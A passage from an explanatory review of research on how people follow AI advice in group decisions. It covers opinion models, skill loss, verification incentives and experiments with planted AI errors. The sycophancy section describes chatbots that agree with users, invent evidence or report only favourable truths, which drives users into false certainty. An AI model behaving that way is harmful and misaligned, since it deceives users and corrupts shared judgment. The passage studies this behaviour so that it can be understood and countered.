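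The next case adds an assistant that trains on both buildings in proportion to their size and replaces half of its output each round (ρ = 0.5). Reliance on it is 0.1 in the large building and 0.6 in the small one. Its first output is $166,700, exactly the benchmark, but by then residents have talked to their neighbours, and the large building averages $190,900 and the small one $128,600. One round later the averages are $183,400 and $158,600, and the assistant's output has risen to $168,400 because it now trains on opinions that have shifted towards the large building's view. Everyone ends up at about $175,900, as they would without an assistant.

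Other ways of sharing out the same average reliance, about 0.27, give very different results:

| Reliance in the large and small building | Learning gap, fast retraining (ρ = 0.5) | Learning gap, slow retraining (ρ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | $9,200 | $9,200 |
| 0.35 and 0.10 | $1,500 | $400 |
| 0.27 and 0.27 | $4,200 | $1,000 |
| 0.10 and 0.60 | $9,300 | $2,700 |

The assistant helps most when the people with too much influence use it, because it brings them views they would otherwise rarely hear. When mainly the small building's residents use it, they replace their own information with an average that mostly reflects the large building's views, while the large building's residents hear little from them in return.

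Slow retraining helps in every row because the assistant's first output records what people thought before they influenced each other. The assistant repeats that record until retraining overwrites it with the results of the discussion, which happens sooner when retraining is fast.

In their central theorem, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when ρ is above a threshold, a designer can choose from a range of training weights that shrink the learning gap for every pattern of reliance, with β1 and β2 anywhere between 0 and 1, and across a range of segregation between the groups. Essentially no training weights work in all these cases when ρ is below the threshold, which their proof shows is at least 0.5.

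Very uneven reliance causes the problem. If the large building ignores the assistant, the assistant helps only if it favours the small building. With ρ = 0.5, their formulas then require the large building's share of the training data to be below 54%. If instead the large building relies on the assistant almost completely and the small one hardly at all, the small building already has extra influence because its views barely move. The large building's share must then be above 61%, so no share meets both conditions. With ρ = 0.95 the limits become 72% and 58%, and any share between them works for every pattern of reliance. In this network, such a share becomes possible at a ρ of about 0.69.

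This result concerns designing for unknown users. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that if the designer knows the network and both groups' reliance, equal or not, there are always some training weights that help. They prove two further results only for groups that rely on the assistant equally. First, training data that tilt far enough towards the majority make the learning gap larger than with no assistant, and the harm grows with segregation. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, this happens when the majority gets more than 80% of the training weight. Second, if reliance is low, assistants that give the minority more than half of the training weight help only at moderate levels of segregation. With little segregation they overcorrect, and with a lot of it the two groups have too little contact to limit the overcorrection.

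They then compare one global assistant with local ones. There are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. A local assistant trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Under these assumptions, local assistants improve learning on both topics, and replacing them with a global assistant makes learning worse on at least one.

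The set-up favours the local assistants, though. The global assistant must use the same training weights for both topics, while a real one could draw on doctors for medical questions and builders for questions about roofs. People who know nothing about a topic also start with a belief of zero, which others average into their own beliefs as if it were information.

The case for slow retraining has a similar weakness. The truth never changes in this model and nobody learns anything new after the first round, so an outdated assistant does no harm. It would do harm if roof prices were rising quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate reliance, segregation or retraining speed from data, and they leave future experiments to test whether changing the training weights has the predicted effects.

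### Sycophancy over a long conversation

An assistant can also repeat a single user's beliefs back to her. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In the model, vaccines are safe, and she starts with a 50% belief that they are. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

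The chatbot mixes two kinds of reply at a fixed rate. An impartial reply reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random, while a sycophantic reply supports whatever the user has just said, even if that means inventing evidence. In the basic version, the user believes that every reply is impartial.

One reply in favour of the false claim moves a user from 50% to 60% confidence in it. She is then more likely to voice that claim in the next round, and a sycophantic reply will support it again. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. The danger falls on heavy users, because she needs twelve more replies for the claim than against it and can't reach 99% if she asks only eleven times.

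They simulated 10,000 conversations at each rate of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with a fully impartial chatbot, but significantly more common when just one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of all users ended up convinced of the falsehood. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, did less damage at every rate, so agreeing with the user adds to the harm of false information.

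Under the same rules, if a thousand such users each started out 60% sure of a falsehood, about 600 would voice it in the first round. After long conversations with a completely sycophantic chatbot, about 740 would be convinced of it. The group would shift further toward the falsehood even though its members never talked to each other.

Chandra and colleagues test two remedies. The first is to restrict the chatbot to true evidence, which lowers the rate of spirals but doesn't eliminate them, because the chatbot can still select which truths to report. When it has two pieces of evidence to pick from, at least one favours the false claim 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. The second is to tell the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She doesn't know how often it is, so she estimates this from its replies while also judging the claim.

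There is a good argument that such a user should be safe, because she can discount agreement from a source that agrees with everyone. If she knows that half the replies are sycophantic, one that supports her false opinion moves her only from 50% to about 53%, while one that contradicts her counts as much as before. If she starts at 50% and is right about how the chatbot might behave, probability theory also caps her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood at 1 in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considers possible. The very high rates in the basic version therefore depend on the user's mistaken belief that the chatbot is impartial, even though she updates on its replies as an ideal Bayesian would.

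The simulations support much of this argument. Informed users spiralled far less often at every rate of sycophancy, and even less often once it reached 60%, because such frequent agreement is easy to detect. Between 10% and 50%, however, they still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Combining the two remedies did not reduce spiralling to the impartial chatbot's level either. For informed users, a chatbot that selected true evidence was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues add that small risks matter when chatbots have so many users, quoting OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

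A user who concludes that the chatbot nearly always flatters her discounts its answers, so she stops learning from it and stays near 50%. She avoids the false conviction, but her use of the chatbot doesn't help the group.

The rate of sycophancy is the only assumption in the model backed by a measurement. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50% to 70% across several leading models of the time. They chose plausible values for the strength of the evidence and the 99% threshold. Real users are also not ideal Bayesians. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and kept spiralling anyway. Experiments are needed to test whether ordinary users discount flattery.

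### Skill loss and tipping points

Both models treat people's abilities as fixed. Two papers from late 2026 drop that assumption: *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues) and *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte), which builds on a closely related model.

Everyone in these models works either alone or with AI. The benefit of working alone depends on the person's own skill, which Lambiotte measures from 0 to 1. Working with AI gives a fixed benefit b, minus a crowding penalty that grows with the share of people using it, because similar outputs lose value when originality counts. Skill rises towards its maximum with practice and decays with reliance on AI. From time to time, a person compares their benefit with a random peer's and is more likely to copy the peer's way of working if the peer's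 benefit is higher. They don't foresee what their own benefit would be after switching, so a long-time AI user who copies a skilled independent worker starts with the little skill they have left.

Skill loss makes AI adoption self-reinforcing, because working alone becomes less rewarding as fewer people practise. Crowding has the opposite effect. When skill loss is the stronger force, a population can be stable with either low AI use and high skill or high AI use and low skill, and a small change in b can move it from one state to the other.

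Lambiotte works out the tipping points without crowding. Experts with a skill of 1 adopt AI only if b, what an AI user earns, exceeds 1. Once everyone relies on AI, going back is much harder. The first person to stop using it has almost no skill and regains it gradually, so she may give up before she earns enough for others to copy her. The population stops using AI only if the average skill of such people, over the time they go without it, exceeds b. With Lambiotte's standard settings, that requires b to fall below 0.32. At b = 0.6, experts would never adopt AI, but a population that already relied on it would keep using it, and everyone would earn 0.6 instead of 1.

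A temporary advantage can be enough to lock a population into high AI use. In simulations where a few people randomly try the other way of working, Lambiotte temporarily raised the advantage of using AI, b, from 0.6 to 1.2. When the increase lasted 15 time units, every population returned to low use. About 30% of populations stayed at high use after 16 units, and all of them did after 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, this is roughly four months of low prices. Faster skill loss shortens the time needed to lock a population in, but the value of b below which it returns to low use depends only on how fast people relearn. Doubling the speed of relearning raises that threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, which suggests that retraining people who stop using AI would do more to make high use reversible than slowing their skill loss.

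Average skill is a poor predictor of how a population will change. For example, two towns of 1,000 people could each have 700 AI users and 600 skilled people, with a payoff of 0.6 for using AI.

| | Skilled non-users (of 300) | Skilled AI users (of 700) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 300 | 300 | Everyone returns to independent work |
| Second town | 60 | 540 | Everyone ends up using AI |

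These outcomes follow from the boundary that Lambiotte found in simulations. People decide whether to use AI by comparing it with what the non-users around them earn. In the first town, non-users earn 1 on average, so AI looks worse by comparison. In the second, they earn 0.2, and the skills of the 540 capable AI users decay unnoticed. Near the boundary, a unit of skill affects the outcome about three times as much in a non-user as in an AI user. For populations with 70% adoption, average starting skill predicted the outcome of 86% of simulation runs. Tracking each group's average skill and the spread of skill among non-users raised this to 97%.

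Frigerio and colleagues find that lasting differences between users and non-users make lock-in less likely. If people often switch between using AI and working without it, everyone's skill stays near the average and falls as adoption grows. In their example, both states are then stable for any b between about 0.33 and 0.92. If people keep to one way of working long enough for their skills to adjust, non-users stay skilled and remain worth copying, and the range shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96. However, such a population can become unequal, splitting into experts and people who depend on AI.

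They also find that more varied AI output can make high adoption harder to reverse, because it weakens the crowding that holds adoption back. This complicates efforts to reduce shared errors by making AI answers more diverse. However, crowding matters only where originality is rewarded, and in a vote about the roof, a person loses nothing by giving the same answer as everyone else.

For collective decisions, the main worry is that skill loss weakens the independent judgments that would otherwise outvote an assistant's mistake. In the one-shot model of majority voting, when the other voters are 70% accurate, a wrong answer can win once 28.6% of voters copy the assistant. If lost practice lowers the others' accuracy to 60%, that threshold falls to 17%. Neither skill model includes mistakes by the assistant, and both assume that people see exactly what AI-assisted work earns. If people didn't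 notice an assistant's errors, they would overestimate its benefit and adopt it too readily.

The evidence for the models' assumptions is partial. Frigerio and colleagues cite research implying that unused cognitive skills lose half their strength within weeks to months. They also cite randomised experiments in which AI help with mathematics and reading improved performance at the time but could reduce later performance without it, though they caution that such short-term effects do not establish lasting losses. Earlier studies have measured the growing similarity of AI-assisted writing, but not the loss these models attribute to crowding. Lambiotte does not calibrate his models against data, and his main model assumes that the payoff from work done with AI does not depend on the user's own skill. Both models assume that using AI always erodes skill, although novices may learn from a good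 assistant.

### Who checks the answers?

Even people who keep their skills may not use them to check an assistant's work. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, treats this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by not verifying AI output when the task calls for verification, whatever the other player does, although both would be better off if both verified.

Two co-authors might each use an assistant for half of a report. Checking takes an author three hours and saves each of them two hours of corrections later. If both check, each gains an hour. If only one checks, she loses an hour and her colleague gains two. If neither checks, neither gains or loses time. Each author therefore saves an hour by not checking, whatever the other does, so neither checks. The temptation to skip checking is stronger in a large group, because each person's checking makes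 almost no difference to the result.

Hila argues that this can lead to "delegation lock-in", in which careful users stop checking because they can't keep pace with those who don't check. Errors then build up while people become worse at spotting them, and delegating still benefits each individual. He also describes a more hopeful outcome in which a lasting minority of users who verify answers or want to understand them prevents full lock-in. Open discussion in small groups can create an obligation to check. In larger groups, disclosure rules, audits and penalties can change individuals' incentives.

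This result depends on an order of payoffs that Hila assumes rather than measures, and a small change to that order produces a different game. If one check caught every error in the report and saved each author four hours, an author whose colleague had skipped the check would gain an hour by doing it herself. The stable outcome would then be one checker and one free rider, and this uneven checking would be enough to keep the errors out. The dilemma is also weaker where mistakes mainly harm the person who makes them, as when someone uses an assistant for her own tax return. It is strongest in votes and other shared decisions, where one person does the checking and everyone else gets most of the benefit.

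## Experiments on whether people follow AI advice

Whether a crowd adopts or outvotes an assistant's mistake depends largely on how often its members copy wrong answers compared with right ones. These rates are assumptions in the models, but experimenters can measure them by giving people advice of known quality and recording how often they follow it.

### Early experiments with algorithms

In the first of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 participants played the part of admissions officers and predicted from application data how well business students would do. One group first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the students' actual results, a second made 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The model forecast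 better than the humans in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecasts.

Later papers sometimes cited this as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had seen neither the model nor the human perform chose the model more often. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. The advice was always the average of 415 earlier guesses, but some participants were told it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average estimate of people in a past experiment. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to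 people. Logg and colleagues asked researchers in the field to predict the result of a similar experiment, and the researchers expected the opposite. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters.

These findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may favour a machine's advice at first and stop following it after they notice an error. In a group, the members who notice an error might stop following the advice while the others continue, which would make uptake more uneven.

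### When people prefer AI

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, looked for a pattern behind such mixed results with a meta-analysis, which pools the findings of earlier research. They covered 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan, the business school of co-author Jackson Lu. In their account, people favour AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't call for treatment tailored to the individual. Otherwise they favour the human, as Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*.

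A member of the housing cooperative might therefore rely on an assistant to price the roof but want a person's advice on whether to sell her flat after a divorce. When a group needs one answer for everybody, there is little to personalise, so on this account uptake should be fairly high wherever people consider the AI capable. One of Logg's experiments fits this account less well, because participants gave more weight to an algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction, though they were predicting a stranger's feelings and not their own.

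Qin and colleagues also tested whether features of the studies changed the result. The features listed in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* include whether the AI was a robot or software, whether each participant judged both the AI and the human or only one of them, and whether the researchers measured an attitude or a behaviour.

Group decisions depend on whether people follow AI advice, and their attitudes can be a poor guide to that. Someone who compares two advisers as a bystander has no answer of her own to defend and loses nothing if she is wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. Yet Logg's participants, who had to give an answer themselves, moved further towards the algorithm's advice than towards human advice. People may also praise an adviser and then ignore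 it, since Logg and colleagues cite evidence that people stick to their intuitions even while admitting that another judgment is more likely to be right. A survey in which most people say they distrust AI is therefore weak evidence that they don't follow it.

Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covers 440 effects from experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. The average aversion to AI was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion depends heavily on context, changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

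Some apparent algorithm aversion may have little to do with AI. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated the precision of their own information and less because they underrated the AI. This overconfidence is different from algorithm aversion, but it has the same effect on a group's average.

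### Planted mistakes

Most of this research concerns statistical formulas or advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. A chatbot also gives fluent reasons for its answer, and people can question it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants to see what happens when a chatbot is wrong.

Participants answered seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a typical puzzle of this kind, five printers take five minutes to print five posters, and the question is how long 100 printers need to print 100 posters. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five. Each puzzle had a chat window beside it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants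 could consult it as much as they liked, ignore it or overrule it.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to this assistant and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

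The 79.8% figure overstates over-reliance, because many people would have made the planted mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it averages over all puzzles with a wrong assistant, including those where people didn't open the chat. People consulted the assistant on 52.8% of these puzzles. If it affected only those answers, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a correct assistant raised accuracy by about 46 points on the puzzles where people consulted it.

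Shaw and Nave's participants could tell good advice from bad, but not well. Over all puzzles, including those where they didn't consult the assistant, they asked for and followed its answer about 50% of the time when it was right and 42% when it was wrong. They were much less selective than the voters in the earlier example of two towns who were good at spotting mistakes, who copied right answers 32% of the time and wrong ones 12%. Participants were also more confident with the assistant than without it (77% against 65%), and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

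Participants varied in how much they used the assistant, and its mistakes affected some much more than others. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used it once or never, and their accuracy did not differ reliably between the puzzles it got right and those it got wrong. Among the other 315, those without a time limit solved 80.0% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

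### Time pressure, pay and feedback

The second experiment also gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, they solved 32.6% of the puzzles, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. They consulted the assistant about as often as people with unlimited time, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selectively they followed it. Participants with the time limit who used the assistant regularly solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. A timeout counted as a wrong answer, so part of the drop in accuracy under the time limit reflects unfinished puzzles.

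In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer after consulting the assistant | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed a correct answer after consulting the assistant | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Puzzles solved without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
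| Puzzles solved when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback made people more willing to reject bad advice and to follow good advice, which general suspicion would not have done. But they also improved people's unaided answers. Unpaid participants did about 12 points worse with a wrong assistant than alone, and paid participants about 19 points worse. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the harm grew with pay, but it clearly did not disappear.

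The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. This matters for groups because they have good reason to be careful in many decisions but get no quick feedback on them. The cooperative will learn the price of its roof only after it has set the budget, and a jury may never learn whether its verdict was right.

### Who followed the wrong answers

Shaw and Nave also measured trust in AI, fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems) and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). In the first experiment, one standard deviation more trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5, and one standard deviation more fluid intelligence cut those odds to about a quarter. A person who would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers would follow roughly 93% with the higher trust, or 48% with the higher fluid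 intelligence. People with a high need for cognition consulted the assistant less and did better when it was wrong. But once they consulted it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

Trust was the most consistent predictor. In the second experiment, it was the only one of the three that predicted whether people followed the assistant after consulting it. Across all three experiments combined, people who trusted the assistant less, were more intelligent or had a greater need for cognition corrected its mistakes more successfully. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of chatbots as search tools, supports the finding on trust. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted it more gave fewer correct answers, while those who knew more about chatbots gave more.

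These links don't establish causes. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the assistant may have led them to report more trust in it. Intelligence also helps people solve the puzzles with or without an assistant.

Regular users of the assistant and people who barely used it had nearly identical intelligence scores, 6.12 and 6.16 out of 13, but quite different levels of trust. In the averaging model, a group benefits when the people who would do worst alone rely most on a good assistant. Here, use of the assistant was related much more to attitude than to ability, so it was only slightly concentrated among those people.

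### Losing "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to answer a puzzle, but people in most real groups can abstain. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects willingness to abstain in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer.

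The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted an unreliable model because following one that is usually right may be sensible. Step 3.5 Flash was also easy to build into their survey. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad advice but do not measure how often they receive it.

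In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with stored AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments that recorded accuracy, people who were not paid for accuracy answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 30 without AI to 76 with it.

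Some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The fourth experiment reminded them of this before every question. In its results table, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and declined questions.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
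| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people consult the assistant a little less, 4.5 times instead of 5.3 over the six questions, and decline to answer somewhat more often. They still answered far too often. Because rewards and penalties were equal, answering made money on average only when a person was more than 50% likely to be right. The shares in the table imply an average loss of 36 cents per person with AI and 3 cents without it, whereas people who declined every question would have lost nothing.

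In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Without payment, people declined only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when they had no AI. Search engines and writing tools increasingly show AI answers that users didn't ask for, and this could remove one source of uneven uptake. People who never consult an assistant escape its mistakes, but they can't avoid seeing an answer that is already on the screen.

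A group can decide better when members who don't know the answer abstain. Suppose a hundred members of the cooperative vote on whether the old roof contains asbestos. Thirty know the right answer, ten are mistaken and sixty would leave the ballot blank. The right answer wins by 30 to 10. But if the assistant is wrong and 21 of the sixty vote as it suggests, the wrong answer wins by 31 to 30, even though everyone who knew the right answer still votes for it.

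Marcoccia and colleagues found that some participants changed their minds for the worse. AI users answered more questions than the others but got fewer right in total, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as leading people to answer questions they would have skipped. The researchers did not test an assistant that is usually right, and people might abstain more or less often with one.

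### A fixed weight on advice

People who have information the assistant lacks are well placed to correct a shared error. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people use such information well. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's forecasts. They sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

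Suppose an algorithm predicts that an ice-cream shop will sell 100 cones but has no data on a street festival that will add 60. The manager knows about the festival and forecasts 150. She would do best to add the festival's effect to the algorithm's figure, which gives 160. If she averages the two forecasts, she gets 125. On an ordinary day, the algorithm correctly predicts 100 and the manager guesses 80, so averaging gives 90. She relied on the algorithm too much when she had information the algorithm lacked, and too little on the ordinary day, when she had none to add.

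People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using a roughly constant weight whether or not they have valuable private information. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this habit naive advice weighting. It raised prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

The pattern gives some support to the simplifying assumption that people weigh good and bad advice alike. When they do, a group loses some of what its members know and the assistant doesn't. For example, a co-op member may know about asbestos in the roof that the assistant has no way of detecting. If she moves her estimate her usual 40% towards the assistant's price, the group's average reflects only 60% of the difference between their estimates.

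Zonca, Giampino and colleagues had 89 people work with seven artificial advisers that differed in skill and in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. According to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, they concluded that people adapt to advisers but use their advice less well than they could. A person might therefore learn which assistant deserves more weight overall but still not notice when it is wrong on a particular question.

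### Remedies for individuals

In three studies of paid forecasting, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Giving people this control helps when the algorithm is better than its users, but if the algorithm is badly wrong, it spreads mistakes to people who would otherwise have ignored the algorithm.

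Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to help people judge when to depart from the advice. Telling participants what information the algorithm used cut their prediction errors by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined that information. Encouraging participants to adjust the algorithm's forecast only for what they alone knew, instead of averaging it with their own, cut errors by 34%. These methods suit a formula with a short list of inputs. A chatbot trained on vast amounts of text has no such list, so its users would find it harder to work out what information it lacks.

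Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the work instead. The AI decides alone when it is confident, and people decide the remaining cases after seeing its prediction. They estimate that showing people the predictions adds almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. This approach avoids the problem of people overrating themselves, but it relies on the AI's confidence being justified, because no one reviews the cases it decides alone.

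### Rare errors, long use and higher stakes

The assistants in these experiments were made to give wrong answers far more often than current assistants do. About half of the answers were wrong in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and nearly all were wrong in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. If people treated a better assistant the same way, access would help the average user as long as the assistant was right more than 36% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, the gain would be 23 points. But users would all still do worse on the same few questions, the ones the assistant got wrong, and those are where a group most needs independent answers.

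People may respond differently to a better assistant. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports the worry that the more people trust AI, the less likely they are to catch its mistakes. They might then reject even fewer wrong answers than Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants, who rejected a fifth. But rare mistakes may also stand out more. An experiment with seven puzzles cannot settle this, because people need time to learn how reliable an assistant is.

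How much people rely on AI advice can also change with longer use, in different ways for different people. MIT News describes a study of AI help in judging news, led by Anku Rani and Valdemar Danry, in which a fifth of participants gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. About a quarter of all participants felt they were improving while their performance declined. An experiment with a single short session would miss much of this change in both groups.

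The stakes were also low, at 10 or 20 cents per question. Surgeons and investors have much stronger reasons to check an answer, but a small personal stake is realistic for a voter in a large electorate, so these experiments may describe voters better than they describe surgeons. They provide less evidence about what people do when they can check elsewhere, because Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether theirs looked for a second source.

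## Experiments on who follows AI advice: skill, expertise and trust

In the averaging model, the housing cooperative's budget improved when the novices used the assistant and got worse when only the builders used it, although average uptake was the same. Real groups could resemble either case, depending on whether the people who err most on their own also rely most on AI, and whether they can tell good AI advice from bad.

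Experiments often fail to separate three things that can each vary with skill: asking for advice, following it and gaining from it. Gains are a poor measure of how much people follow advice. Suppose an assistant is right 76% of the time, and two people each copy it on a random 40% of questions. One is right 60% of the time alone, and copying raises her accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. The other is right 70% of the time alone and gains only 2.4 points. Both rely on the assistant equally, but the first has more mistakes to correct. AI can therefore help the least skilled people most even if they rely on it as much as others do, or somewhat less.

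### Who asks

In a puzzle experiment by Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, less able participants asked an AI for help more often and sooner than more able ones. The 132 participants, all American residents with a university degree, used logical clues to put six objects in the right order. After a first round alone, some could ask an AI for help once per puzzle, but they lost a fifth of a point for asking if they then solved it. In the version with the most useful AI, which revealed the positions of three objects, the less able half of participants asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for the more able half.

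We can roughly estimate how such a gap could affect a group by using these rates as the weights that the cooperative's novices and builders give the assistant. As before, the novices guess 30 too high, the builders are right and the assistant is 10 too high. The budget would be 13.5 too high with equal weights and 12.4 too high with the unequal ones, so the unequal pattern helps only a little.

The AI in this experiment never made a mistake, so asking more often carried no risk of getting a wrong answer. The price may also have discouraged people who could manage alone, and most chatbots don't charge by the question. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, where asking was free, regular users and people who barely used the assistant had nearly the same intelligence scores.

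Heavier use also hurt later performance. In a final round without AI, less able participants who had previously had the useful AI placed 2.63 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.36 for less able participants who had never had an AI. Among more able participants, the figures were 5.19 and 4.82. The groups were small, with 43 people in the useful-AI condition, but the result suggests that people who ask for the most advice may also learn the least from practice.

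### One signal, two labels

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, studied which primary care physicians in Denmark follow AI. They gave 372 doctors six descriptions of invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative test result, and estimated again. For some doctors the result came from a dipstick, the cheap urine test they use every day, and for others it came from an AI tool that used the patient's medical history and the dipstick result. The researchers told both groups that the result would be positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones.

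Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, but by 7.6 points (41%) less after the same result from the AI. Most of the difference came from doctors who hardly responded to the AI. About 34% of those shown AI results changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% of those shown dipstick results. The rest responded to a positive AI result as strongly as their colleagues did to a positive dipstick result.

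The comparison here is with a chemical test rather than a human adviser, so this isn't quite algorithm aversion. The AI also drew on medical history that the doctors had already partly seen in the description, so its result may have given them less new information than a dipstick result would. That could justify a smaller adjustment, but it hardly explains why a third of doctors made almost none.

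Huang and colleagues linked the survey to national records and found no sign that the doctors who ignored the AI were better doctors. Those who used it and those who ignored it did not differ meaningfully in their clinics' overall antibiotic prescribing, use of second-choice antibiotics or rates of avoidable hospital admission. Nor did they differ in their survey-based prescribing thresholds, which can serve as a proxy for diagnostic skill under further assumptions. Doctors who used the AI were more likely to work in clinics with many email and video consultations. On these measures, following the AI was roughly unrelated to skill but clustered by clinic. However, the measures are indirect and most describe a whole clinic's practice, so they could miss a modest link between a doctor's own accuracy and her reliance on the AI.

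Doctors who used the AI tended to misread it by treating positive and negative results as equally informative. Given the tool's stated accuracy, a negative result is more informative, so a doctor who starts with an estimate of 50% should move to 67% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one. Doctors shown the dipstick came close to this. The average response to the AI implies a move from 50% to about 65% or 35%, and this pattern persisted when Huang and colleagues looked only at doctors who used the tool. They suggest that doctors learn in medical training what a negative dipstick means but have no such rule for a new tool.

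Doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. The AI had made no error, but many doctors can still make the same prescribing error if they misread the same tool in the same way.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In a second part of the experiment, doctors saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Half of them learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick result added little or nothing. These doctors should have changed their estimates by about 7 points less than the doctors who saw two independent results, but they changed them by almost exactly as much, even with a reminder on every screen.

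In one version, a positive AI result that already took the dipstick result into account should have raised a doctor's probability estimate from 50% to 75%. Treating the dipstick as separate evidence would raise it to 86%. If the dipstick result was misleading, she and every colleague who reasons the same way would count its error twice.

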